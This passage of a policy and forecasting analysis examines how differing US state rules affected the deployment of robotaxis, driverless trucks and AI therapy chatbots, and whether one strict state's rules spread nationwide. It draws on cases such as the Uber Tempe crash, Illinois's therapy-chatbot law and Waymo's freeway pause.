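Uber's Volvo was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving to avoid radar interference. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Each car had carried two employees until the previous autumn, when Uber cut the crew to one so that it could run more cars.

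The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

California's rules might not have saved her, because they required trained and attentive operators but not two per car, and Uber held a California permit by then. If Arizona had reviewed Uber's testing plan, it could have asked the questions the board asked later, such as how the company would notice a distracted operator. The board acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules make testing safer.

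Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the Tempe crash but did not change the state's rules. Uber resumed testing that December in Pittsburgh, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Pennsylvania had just introduced a voluntary permit, partly because of the crash, and all six developers testing there had applied for one. State officials told the board that companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. A developer whose reputation has suffered may prefer a state that will vouch for it to one with fewer rules.

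### When driverless taxis began carrying passengers

The table lists the first six states with a driverless taxi service open to the public and the month each state's first service opened. Early services were often small, and some began with limited hours or only invited riders.

| State | Service began | Company | Driverless operation legal since | Rules at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | October 2020 | Waymo | 2015 | Written statement, which the state did not check |
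| California | June 2022 | Cruise | 2018 | DMV permits for each stage, and a utilities commission permit |
| Texas | December 2022 | Cruise | 2017 | Basic conditions, no state permit, no city rules |
| Georgia | June 2025 | Waymo | 2017 | No human driver needed for highly automated cars |
| Nevada | September 2025 | Zoox (free rides) | 2017 | No human driver needed for highly automated cars |
| Florida | January 2026 | Waymo | 2019 | No human driver needed; cities could not add rules |

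California was the second state to get a driverless taxi service, 20 months after Arizona and six months before Texas, despite its stricter rules. This suggests that light regulation was not the main thing that attracted companies. California also had the shortest wait between legalising driverless operation and getting a taxi service, at about four years, compared with about five in Arizona and Texas and six to eight in the other three states.

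Those waits were long mostly because the technology was not ready. In 2015 nobody had a car that could safely carry paying passengers without a driver, so Arizona's permission had little effect for years. Forecasters can learn almost nothing about a launch date from a law allowing a product that does not exist yet. Permission starts to matter once a company has a working product, which happened here around October 2020.

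California's requirements affected how companies operated. In 2025 Tesla offered rides in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat and nobody in the driver's seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it lacked the permits for driverless service, its employees drove. This comparison is more informative than most because the company, cars and year were the same but the rules differed.

A strict state can also stop a service that a lenient state allows. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had hit. The California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later, and Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country. Austin then had no driverless taxis for the public until March 2025, although no Texas rule had changed.

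### Driverless trucks

California's rules banned the testing and deployment of automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which ruled out nearly all freight trucks.

| State | First driverless freight | Rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | August 2021: Gatik's medium-sized trucks carried goods between two Walmart sites | State approval for commercial operation |
| Arizona | December 2021: TuSimple sent a heavy truck about 80 miles with nobody aboard, as a test | Written statement |
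| Texas | April 2025: Aurora began regular paid loads by heavy truck between Dallas and Houston | Basic conditions, no state permit |
| California | None before the ban ended in April 2026 | Ban on automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more |

Texas was the first state with a regular driverless heavy-truck service. A few weeks after launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, but the software continued to drive. Texas would have been attractive even without its permissive law, since it has long, straight highways, mild winters and heavy freight traffic. California had no service because of its ban, but Texas might have been first anyway.

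Companies could get around the ban without moving their engineers. Kodiak, a truck developer headquartered in Mountain View, California, hauled freight in Texas. A truck company can easily develop in one state and operate in another because freight routes can be anywhere.

California lifted its ban on heavy autonomous trucks with its April 2026 rules. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says the rules create the state's first pathway for testing and deploying these trucks and leave the utilities commission's separate robotaxi requirements unchanged. A truck developer must complete 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before applying for commercial deployment. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that some provisions will take effect later than others. Kodiak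 welcomed the rules for their clarity.

Ten test trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year would cover the required million miles in a year. A company that began testing in autumn 2026 could finish in autumn 2027, but the DMV would also need time to review each application. Regular driverless freight in California is therefore unlikely before the end of 2027, and 2028 is a better central estimate, which would put the state about three years behind Texas. A larger fleet could shorten the testing, but the reviews would still take time.

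### New York's refusal

New York requires a licensed operator in the car, so driverless taxis are illegal there. Waymo received a permit in August 2025 to test a few cars in New York City with a specialist at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial robotaxi pilots outside the city. She withdrew the proposal in February, and the city's test permits lapsed in March.

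Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the outcome to politicians, labour unions and the taxi lobby rather than to technical obstacles. Sayers (2026), in *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now*, agrees that the main reason was to protect local workers, and reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani intends to weigh taxi drivers' interests when deciding on rules. Both articles rely on the same *New York Times* report, so they count as one account. Safety was also a real concern, since Waymo had recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis after cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones.

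In 2015 Uber could rely on its New York riders to lobby city hall. By 2026 Waymo was providing 500,000 paid trips a week in ten other cities, but it had no New York customers to lobby for it. Waiting for permission protected Waymo's cars and reputation but left it without the political support that Uber had gained by launching first. A chatbot company that obeyed a ban from the start would be in a similar position, although people who had used its product before the ban might still complain.

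### Which states passed laws, and why

Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, examined state laws on automated vehicles passed between 2010 and 2023, using a database from the National Conference of State Legislatures. They found that 18 states had authorised testing on public roads, and only five had addressed the privacy of data collected by vehicles. Northeastern states were cautious, southern states such as Texas and Florida were more permissive, and midwestern states such as Michigan focused on research and development. They call California the clear leader in making policy.

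Other counts differ because they measure different things. The NTSB counted 29 states with some policy on automated vehicle testing in June 2019, including Arizona despite its minimal conditions. Buckley and colleagues reproduce a table from June 2023 in which 23 states allowed deployment, three of them only for commercial vehicles, and ten others and the District of Columbia allowed only testing. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026) puts the number of states allowing full deployment at 26 in April 2026. The number of states with a law is therefore a poor guide to where a company can operate. A forecaster needs to know whether the law lets a vehicle run with nobody in it and whether the company can charge for its service.

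Research has concentrated on why states pass these laws. *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) compared pairs of states statistically and interviewed people involved. It found substantial evidence that states learned from each other, with help from intergovernmental organisations and companies. Mallinson and colleagues add that a company can settle in a state with favourable rules and then press other states to change theirs. Uber's move to Arizona fits the first part of this pattern, but California kept its permits despite Arizona's example. There is much less evidence on whether laws attract testing, and most of it consists of cases like those above.

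### Rules, engineers, markets and weather

Where companies tested probably depended largely on where their engineers worked. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox all had their headquarters in or near San Francisco, and developers like to test where their staff can ride in the car and fix it the same day. California had 62 approved testing permits in early 2019 even though it had the most demanding process. Only six developers were testing in Pennsylvania, where Pittsburgh has its own robotics industry. Permit rules that require some paperwork and reporting do little to move a test programme away from its engineers.

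Market size and weather matter more for paid service. A simple test is whether driverless taxis were carrying passengers in each of the ten largest metropolitan areas by mid-2026. The legal column is based on the June 2023 table.

| Metropolitan area | State law allowed driverless service | Winters usually free of snow | Service by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No | No | No |
| Los Angeles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
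| Chicago | No | No | No |
| Dallas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Houston | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miami | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washington, DC | No | No | No |
| Atlanta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philadelphia | Yes | No | No |
| Phoenix | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the seven areas where the law allowed service had it, and none of the other three did. If service were unrelated to the law, there would be only about a 3% chance that all three areas without permission would be among the four without service. But weather is an even better predictor than the law, and it predicts all ten outcomes correctly. Philadelphia, the only area where the law and the weather give different predictions, had no service. The two explanations can't be separated using these ten areas, because the snowy states were also mostly the cautious ones.

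The law also seems to have been a real barrier in at least some places without driverless service. Buckley and colleagues report that several operators were testing in Washington, DC, and planned to begin service once it became legal. Waymo spent months trying to enter New York. Companies have announced plans for Detroit, so snow is becoming less of an obstacle. As a result, legal permission should explain more of where driverless taxis operate.

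A permissive law is not enough to bring robotaxis to a state. Of the 23 states that allowed deployment in 2023, five had robotaxis by the end of 2025. States such as Mississippi, Nebraska and North Dakota have permissive laws but small cities, and Nebraska and North Dakota also have hard winters. Robotaxi companies may never enter such states while richer markets remain open.

### Base rates for a physical AI service

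At the start of 2025, 20 of the 23 states that allowed deployment had never had a driverless taxi service. Two of them, Georgia and Nevada, got one during the year, which gives a 10% chance of launch per state per year. With so few launches, a standard 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%.

Markets differ widely from the average. At the start of 2025, driverless service was allowed but not yet available in five of the ten largest metropolitan areas: Dallas, Houston, Miami, Atlanta and Philadelphia. Four of them had it 18 months later, which corresponds to a yearly chance of about 66% for each area. A forecaster should use roughly that figure for a big, warm city in a permissive state, and well under 10% for a small state that no company has mentioned.

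A forecast for a state that still requires a human driver starts with the chance that the law changes. Between June 2023 and April 2026, the number of states allowing driverless deployment rose from 23 to 26, or from 20 to 26 if the 2023 count excludes the three commercial-only states. Depending on which 2023 figure is right, a state that did not allow deployment had a 4% to 7% chance per year of allowing it. The 2023 and 2026 counts come from different organisations, so the true rate could lie somewhat outside that range.

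New York's governor has already tried once to legalise driverless taxis, which makes legalisation there more likely, but the opposition that stopped her is unusually strong. A reasonable estimate is a 7% chance that New York legalises them anywhere in the state by the end of 2027. Her proposal excluded New York City, where the chance that residents can hail one by then is nearer 2%.

Even in states that allow robotaxis, these rates are much lower than the 40% yearly launch chance from ride-hailing. A robotaxi company must map each city, build depots and buy vehicles, so it enters a few places a year, starting with the most profitable. The 10% figure therefore suits AI services that need machines, premises or staff in each place, such as delivery robots or automated clinics. It suits software less well, because a medical chatbot could launch on the same day in every state that permits it.

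## What AI companies and users have done under differing state rules

When a state bans an online service, the company often already has users there and must decide quickly whether to stay. There is little direct evidence on how such companies and their users respond: a few therapy apps, one statistical study of election laws, some counts of AI use by state, and older studies of blocked websites. Most of the main state AI laws took effect in 2026 or have yet to take effect, so data on hiring, investment or start-up locations can't show much about their effects yet.

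### Therapy apps in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed a law restricting AI therapy on August 1, 2025. According to *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026), the law forbids an AI system from making therapeutic decisions by itself, holding therapy conversations with clients or reading their emotions. A licensed professional must approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need a client's written consent before using it to record or transcribe a session. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0054*, accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent.

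The state's licensing department (IDFPR) enforces the law, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Its announcement (IDFPR, 2025) cited a news report about an AI therapist that had recommended methamphetamine to a fictional former addict.

Whether the Illinois law covers a product depends heavily on what the company claims the product does. National Law Review lists exemptions for religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, noted in August 2025 that many people use ChatGPT as a therapist although OpenAI does not market it as one, and that the law gives little guidance on such cases. General chatbots stayed available in Illinois.

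Slingshot AI, a start-up, geoblocked its therapy chatbot Ash in Illinois, refusing service to users who appeared to be in the state. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports that people there could not set up a profile and saw a message explaining that the state was still working out its policy. Slingshot AI had marketed Ash as the first AI designed for therapy, so it would have had difficulty claiming the self-help exemption.

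Earkick did not limit access to its chatbot in Illinois, where its co-founder called the law "very muddy", but it changed how it described the app, according to Fortune (2025). The company had at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it because users were writing it in reviews and it helped the app appear in searches. In September 2025 it dropped therapy and medical terms again. Some other apps blocked access in states with bans while others made no changes, according to Newsday, which carried the same Associated Press story.

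There is no public sign that Ash has reopened to new users in Illinois. By May 2026 its App Store listing offered it for "motivation, accountability, support, reflection", which is closer to self-help than to therapy, so it could return under a new description. The company also seems unusually cautious. It pulled Ash out of the United Kingdom over regulatory concerns, according to a headline in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Slingshot AI News & Updates*. As with Lyft and Uber, a forecaster should look at how a company has dealt with other regulators before predicting how it will respond to a new rule.

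There appears to be no public report of a fine under the Illinois law. The department may have settled complaints privately, but no publicly known penalty has given companies that stayed a reason to leave. With one named app that left and one that stayed, the rule of succession gives a 50% chance that the next specialised app leaves, but with only two cases the true probability could be almost anything.

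Some AI products close for reasons other than state rules. Joe Braidwood closed his therapy app, Yara AI, because he had decided that it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). Someone counting closures in the months after the Illinois law could easily mistake Yara's for a response to it.

No one has published figures on how many Illinois residents used AI for mental health support before and after the law. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) cites estimates that one in eight American teenagers and young adults use it this way. At that rate, about 200,000 of Illinois's roughly 1.6 million residents aged 12 to 21 would do so. Most of them probably use general chatbots, which are largely free and remained available after the ban.

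### Which states followed

Nevada's governor signed a similar ban, with fines of up to $15,000, two months before Illinois's. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists the five states that have joined them. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed the same seven.

| State | Enacted | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
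| Nevada | June 2025 | Companies may not offer AI built to provide mental health care, or claim that it can |
| Illinois | August 2025 | AI may not conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions by itself |
| Tennessee | April 2026 | AI may not present itself as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | April 2026 | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice |
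| Colorado | June 2026 | No AI therapy chatbots, and limits on how therapists use AI |
| Vermont | June 2026 | AI may not deliver mental health services independently |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy; starts January 2027 |

These laws are called bans, but they restrict different things. Vermont's covers the service itself. Tennessee's covers how an AI system is presented, so a company could probably comply by changing its wording, as Earkick did.

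The seven states have about 32 million residents, a little under 10% of the country. California would have more than doubled that share, but its governor vetoed a therapy bill on September 30, 2026, after it passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). TechNet, which represents technology companies, had argued that the bill would slow the screening tools that help patients reach care. Professional associations of psychologists, therapists and counsellors supported the bill, as did a health workers' union.

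In 2025 and 2026, seven of the states that did not already have such a law enacted one, a rate of about 7% per state per year. The rate rose from 4% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. At the 2026 rate, about four more states would enact one in 2027. California's chance is higher than average, perhaps 40% by the end of 2027, because the bill passed easily and a new governor takes office in January.

Some states have used older laws against AI companies. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, for practising medicine without a licence. An investigator posing as a patient had found a character that claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a licence number that the state says is not valid. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA ran the same test on other popular companion sites a month after the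 lawsuit. Chatbots on five of them still claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false numbers, so the lawsuit had not stopped the practice among competitors by then.

Character.AI has since gone into bankruptcy. Illinois and other states have asked for limits on any sale of the company's records of private conversations, and they object that its restrictions on minors are voluntary (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). If the service changes or disappears in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether state law, private lawsuits or lack of money caused it.

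### Election laws and AI in campaign material

The only direct statistical test of state AI laws covers a very different subject, AI-generated election content. By the end of 2025, 26 states had laws on such content. Twenty-four required labels, while Texas and Minnesota prohibited the content outright. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) uses websites, emails and posts on X from 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025 to test whether candidates used less AI where such a law applied.

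Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, scored the text, and an OpenAI model scored the images. Each candidate received a score from 0, for no detectable AI content, to 1, for entirely AI content. The detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images. These shares probably understate use. On 340 images that other researchers had already classified, the image detector agreed with them 78% of the time, and most of its mistakes were AI images that it missed.

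The researchers then used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing each state's candidates before and after its law took effect with candidates elsewhere. They adjusted for party, funding and whether the candidate already held the office. The estimate uses only 7,175 candidates because many had no usable material, and only 14 states went from having no law to having one during the period.

| Candidates | Number | Change in AI score under a law | 95% interval |
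|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| City | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Gueorguieva and colleagues conclude that the laws had no overall link to AI use, but that federal candidates used modestly less AI under a law. They warn that these differences are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

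The study did not detect an overall effect, but it could have missed a large one. Average scores were about 0.06 in most types of race in 2024, and relative to that average, the interval runs from a fall of almost 100% to a rise of more than a third.

The federal result is doubtful for a different reason. Of the 956 federal candidates on the researchers' list, all but 18 ran in 2024. The comparison needs federal races in the same state before and after its law, and Utah seems to be the only state that had them, with a special House election in 2023 and a law passed in March 2024. The estimate also looks suspiciously large. House candidates averaged 0.062 in 2024, so a drop of 0.035 would mean that laws aimed at deceptive content had cut all detectable AI content by more than half.

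A second model, which compared candidates across states instead of using before-and-after changes, gave the opposite result. Scores were slightly higher where a law required labels (by 0.003) or prohibited the content (by 0.009).

The study also appears to count California as regulated throughout 2024. It lists AB 2839 as starting on January 1 of that year, but the law took effect only that September, and a judge had blocked most of it by the November election. Even with correct dates, the test would be indirect, because most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content and many apply only in the last one to four months before an election. A candidate who uses AI to write an honest policy page doesn't break the laws that cover only deceptive content, so total AI content could rise even if every campaign complied.

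The evidence on disclosure is clearer. Gueorguieva and colleagues found one AI label on the campaign websites and none in a random sample of 505 X posts with images that the detector had flagged. Candidates have a reason not to disclose AI use. In an experiment by Matthew Dempsey (2026) that the researchers cite, voters rated candidates as less authentic and trustworthy after seeing an AI disclosure.

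*Null Compliance* (2024) examines a New York City law that requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because an employer can treat itself as exempt if it judges that its tool plays a minor part in decisions, and outsiders can't check that judgment. This is a reason for forecasters to assume that few companies will visibly comply with a disclosure rule in its first years unless a regulator can see who is covered.

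### Do people in strict states use AI less?

The most detailed public counts by state come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations and divided each state's share of use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means that a state uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. The District of Columbia scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78. California had by far the most total use, about a quarter of the American total, but a lower score of 2.13.

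Utah was one of the first states to regulate AI and California is one of the most active, so in these figures strict states use AI more, but the rules are unlikely to be the reason. California's law on frontier models had not taken effect when Anthropic collected the data in August 2025, and it regulates developers, not users. Local industries explain more of the difference. Claude's users in California do a lot of information technology work, and those in Washington, DC, do a lot of document editing. Use also rises strongly with income across countries, though the link is looser across American states.

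Claude is only one product, and more than a third of its use was for programming, which favours states with many software engineers. The January 2026 edition of the index reported that low-use states were catching up, and that use per person could become equal across the country within two to five years if the trend continued.

The Census Bureau surveys businesses about their AI use every two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney and colleagues, 2024) used the survey to estimate that about 5% of American firms were using AI in early 2024. Colorado ranked first among the states, at about 7%, and Mississippi last, at under 2%. Colorado did not pass its AI law until that May, so a comparison with other states in 2025 would have wrongly suggested that the law had encouraged firms to use AI.

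None of this evidence isolates the effect of a state's rules on overall AI use. Until better data exist, a forecaster should predict overall use from a state's income and industries, and adjust for its laws only where they remove a particular service or make it noticeably harder to use.

### What users do when a service disappears

People who lose access to an online service can look for a substitute or hide their location, usually with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer somewhere else. Two studies measured both responses.

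Since 2023, many states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, mostly blocked visitors from those states to avoid collecting identity documents, while some competitors ignored the laws. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in each state with such a law to those in a weighted mix of other states whose earlier searches had followed a similar path. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%.

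These percentages start from different totals, so adding them wouldn't show how many people switched. Searches are also only a rough guide to visits, since regular users may go straight to a site. Still, the law clearly sent business to the company that ignored it.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. Searches for VPNs rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

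The drop of one half is hard to believe as a measure of how much programmers depended on the chatbot, which was only four months old, and other things can vary over two days. The quick recovery is easier to believe, but programmers are better than most people at getting around a block, so a ban on a consumer chatbot might hold back other users for longer.

Switching to a substitute should be easier for AI users in 2026 than it was in either case. Italians who lost ChatGPT in 2023 had few good alternatives, and Pornhub's users had to move to sites that were breaking the law. An Illinois resident who can't open an account with Ash can ask several general chatbots the same question for free, without hiding anything. If a state bans a specialised chatbot but not general ones, a reasonable starting estimate, based on judgement, is that three quarters of its users there will switch to another product.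 The share would be much lower for a service that a general chatbot can't imitate, such as one that issues prescriptions.

### What differing rules cost companies

Groups that want one national standard often cite estimates of what differing state laws cost. In the best-known estimate, from 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that privacy laws in all fifty states would impose out-of-state costs on businesses of $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years.

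That figure is a projection from the cost of existing laws, not a measurement of what companies later spent. It is also likely too high if states copy one another, because a company that has built a system for one state's privacy law can reuse much of it for the next. The same reasoning applies to AI, although the therapy laws above suggest that states copy the general idea more closely than the details. The funding is a reason for caution, but the larger problem for a forecaster is that a national total does not help predict which company will leave which state.

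Suppose a therapy app has 100,000 subscribers nationwide who each pay $60 a year. Illinois has about 3.7% of the American population, so the app earns about $222,000 a year there, less than the total of 23 fines of $10,000. In Maine, with about 0.4% of the population, it earns around $24,000 a year, which may not cover legal advice on whether the app is allowed. On these made-up but realistic figures, leaving either state is sensible for a company that expects enforcement. California would bring in about $700,000 a year, which gives the company more reason to change its product than to leave.

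## When companies apply one state's rule everywhere

A company that changes its therapy app to stay in California must decide whether to keep the old version for everyone else. If it drops the old version, California's law shapes what people in Ohio can use, even though Ohio passed no similar law. This is one form of strictest-state convergence, in which companies apply one strict state's requirements in every state or other states copy them. Such convergence depends on conditions that many AI rules do not meet, though both sides of the preemption debate treat it as normal.

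### The California effect and the Brussels effect

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, coined the phrase "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. His main example was car exhaust. In 1970 Congress allowed California to set stricter emission standards than the rest of the country. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level, let California go further again, and let other states choose between the national standards and California's. In 1994, twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer standards.

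Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes legislatures copying California's law from a second form of the California effect, in which no other state changes its law but companies find it cheaper to sell the California version everywhere. For example, Proposition 65, a 1986 California ballot measure, requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. A manufacturer could stop selling in California, label only the goods going there, or label everything. Labelling everything can be cheapest, because a sticker costs less than working out which boxes will end up in California.

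Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, studied the same process in European Union regulation. Her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect* sets out five conditions for it, which also apply to American states.

| Condition | Why it matters | Example from state AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving a big market costs more | California has nearly 12% of Americans and Maine 0.4% |
| Regulatory capacity | Companies can discount a rule that nobody enforces | Colorado's budget for its new AI act covers 0.4 of a post |
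| Strict rules | Only the strictest rule can pull practice upwards | Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers |
| Users who cannot be moved | A company can escape a rule about its own location by relocating | New York's frontier law covers models used in the state |
| A product that is costly to split | Otherwise the company makes a special version for the strict state | A developer trains one model for all its customers |

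Josephson used these conditions to forecast the effect of three possible California AI rules while the European AI Act was still a proposal. He put the chance of a California effect at about 80% for privacy rules on training data, because developers can't tell which data came from Californians and can't cheaply train a second model without it. He gave the same chance to a risk-based law like the European one. He gave only 20% to safety requirements triggered by the amount of computing power used in training, because he saw little political will for such a law and thought a developer could save a copy of a model partway through training and offer that in California.

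California has since passed a frontier law, SB 53, that uses a computing threshold, so Josephson underestimated the political will. No major developer has offered California a less-trained model to avoid the law. His 20% estimate is not clearly wrong, though, because he was considering a rule requiring particular safety features in models above the threshold, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents. His estimate for a risk-based law remains untested because Colorado replaced its version before it applied.

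Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, considers governments as well as companies. When rules differ between places, companies can gain from regulatory arbitrage, but fragmentation raises their compliance costs. He expects this trade-off to push countries with similar interests to form clubs that harmonise their rules, though he also sees a pull towards isolation. American states can't isolate themselves as a country can, since they don't control their borders and the Commerce Clause limits discrimination against outsiders. But they can form clubs, and the three states with frontier laws have begun to look like one.

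### A cost comparison

Bradford's conditions indicate whether each factor makes a company more or less likely to apply one state's rule everywhere, but a forecaster has to weigh the factors against each other. A simple way to do this is to estimate what each response would cost the company and assume it picks the cheapest.

Suppose a company makes $40 million a year in profit nationwide from an AI product, and meeting a new state rule costs it $1 million a year. Running two versions, one for the strict state and one for everywhere else, adds $2 million for engineering, testing and checking where users are. Applying the rule everywhere avoids that $2 million, but the company loses some profit in the other states, perhaps because a longer sign-up puts people off.

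| Yearly cost of each response | State with 12% of the market, rule loses 3% of profit elsewhere | State with 12%, rule loses 10% elsewhere | State with 4%, rule loses 3% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the state | $4.8m | $4.8m | **$1.6m** |
| Comply only there | $3.0m | **$3.0m** | $3.0m |
| Comply everywhere | **$2.1m** | $4.5m | $2.2m |

If a state has 12% of the market, the other states bring in $35.2 million in profit. Losing 3% of that by complying everywhere costs about $1.1 million. Adding $1 million for compliance brings the total to $2.1 million, and the company complies everywhere. Losing 10% costs $3.5 million, which makes running two versions cheaper. The two options cost the same at a loss of about 5.7%, where the lost profit equals the $2 million cost of running two versions. If the state has 4% of the market, leaving it is the cheapest choice.

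If applying the rule everywhere causes a 3% loss in other states, it is cheaper than leaving only when the state has more than about 5.3% of the market. If profit follows population, only California, Texas, Florida and New York are that big. Smaller states can reach the threshold together. The seven states that restrict AI therapy have a little under 10% of the population, so leaving all of them would cost this company nearly $4 million. But they can be counted together only if one product can satisfy all seven laws, and Vermont's and Tennessee's have quite different requirements.

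The table leaves out any profit the company loses in the strict state because of the rule. That loss is the same whether the company runs one version or two, so it affects only the decision to leave the state, and here it would not change any of the three answers.

The company could also ignore the rule. Suppose an enforcement case would cost it $5 million in fines and legal fees. The expected cost of ignoring the rule is then $5 million multiplied by the chance of a case, so in the first column ignoring it is cheaper than complying everywhere if that chance is below 41%. The break-even chance is 60% where running two versions is the best lawful choice, and 32% where leaving is. For a state with 2% of the market, such as Colorado, the break-even chance falls to 16%, because leaving costs only $0.8 million. Even so, a company might ignore Colorado's new act in its first years, when enforcement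 is likely to be light.

This calculation assumes that a company can pay a fine and keep operating. That assumption fits a chatbot company better than a robotaxi company, which can lose its permit and therefore all its business in the state.

### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and by the following autumn offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The order covers only California, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and Arizona, Florida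 and Texas had issued no orders of their own.

Bradford's conditions don't explain this case well, although it looks like a textbook California effect. Waymo could easily have limited the freeway ban to one state and kept freeway rides in Phoenix, because its cars already follow different routes in each city.

Safety is a better explanation, because the same driving software runs in every city. Waymo described the earlier trouble in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing manufacturers must make when they recall vehicles. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted freeway driving. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and by May 21 it had suspended freeway rides nationwide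 (Tolomia, 2026). It recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Seven cars entered active construction lanes on May 18 | Three cars entered a construction closure on November 5; another tried to pass police holding back traffic on November 6 |
| Waymo stopped freeway rides | By May 21, in every market | November 11, in every market |
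| State order | None announced at the time | November 11, California only |
| Time from last incident to pause | One to three days | Five days |

Waymo will stop freeway rides nationally without a public order from any state, as it did in May. It called that restriction voluntary, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). It isn't certain that Waymo decided independently, since the DMV's November statement referred to a "prior restriction" after the May incidents without making clear who had imposed it.

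The timing in November is harder to explain by safety alone. If the incidents had worried Waymo enough to stop everywhere, it could have begun restricting rides on November 7, as it had within a day in May. Instead, it stopped on the day the DMV acted. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports Waymo's explanation that it was reviewing how its cars perform in the other markets. That may well be true, but the order probably prompted the review.

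Reputation and legal liability explain why Waymo also stopped freeway rides outside California. After a regulator has publicly called a company's freeway driving an imminent hazard, a crash on a Phoenix freeway would be very hard to defend to a jury, a governor or the passengers. Waymo also gave up relatively little by stopping, since it still carries more than half a million trips a week on surface streets and most of its operating areas never had freeway rides. California's order therefore affected other states mainly by providing information about a danger, whereas a manufacturer may follow one state's rule everywhere because one production line is cheaper than two.

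Cruise did the same in 2023, halting its driverless cars nationally after California suspended its permits. Ordinary permit requirements have not had this effect. Waymo and Tesla both run services under different rules in California and Texas, and neither has applied California's permit requirements nationwide. A forecaster should therefore expect a strict state's finding that a vehicle is dangerous to affect deployment in other states much more than its routine rules do.

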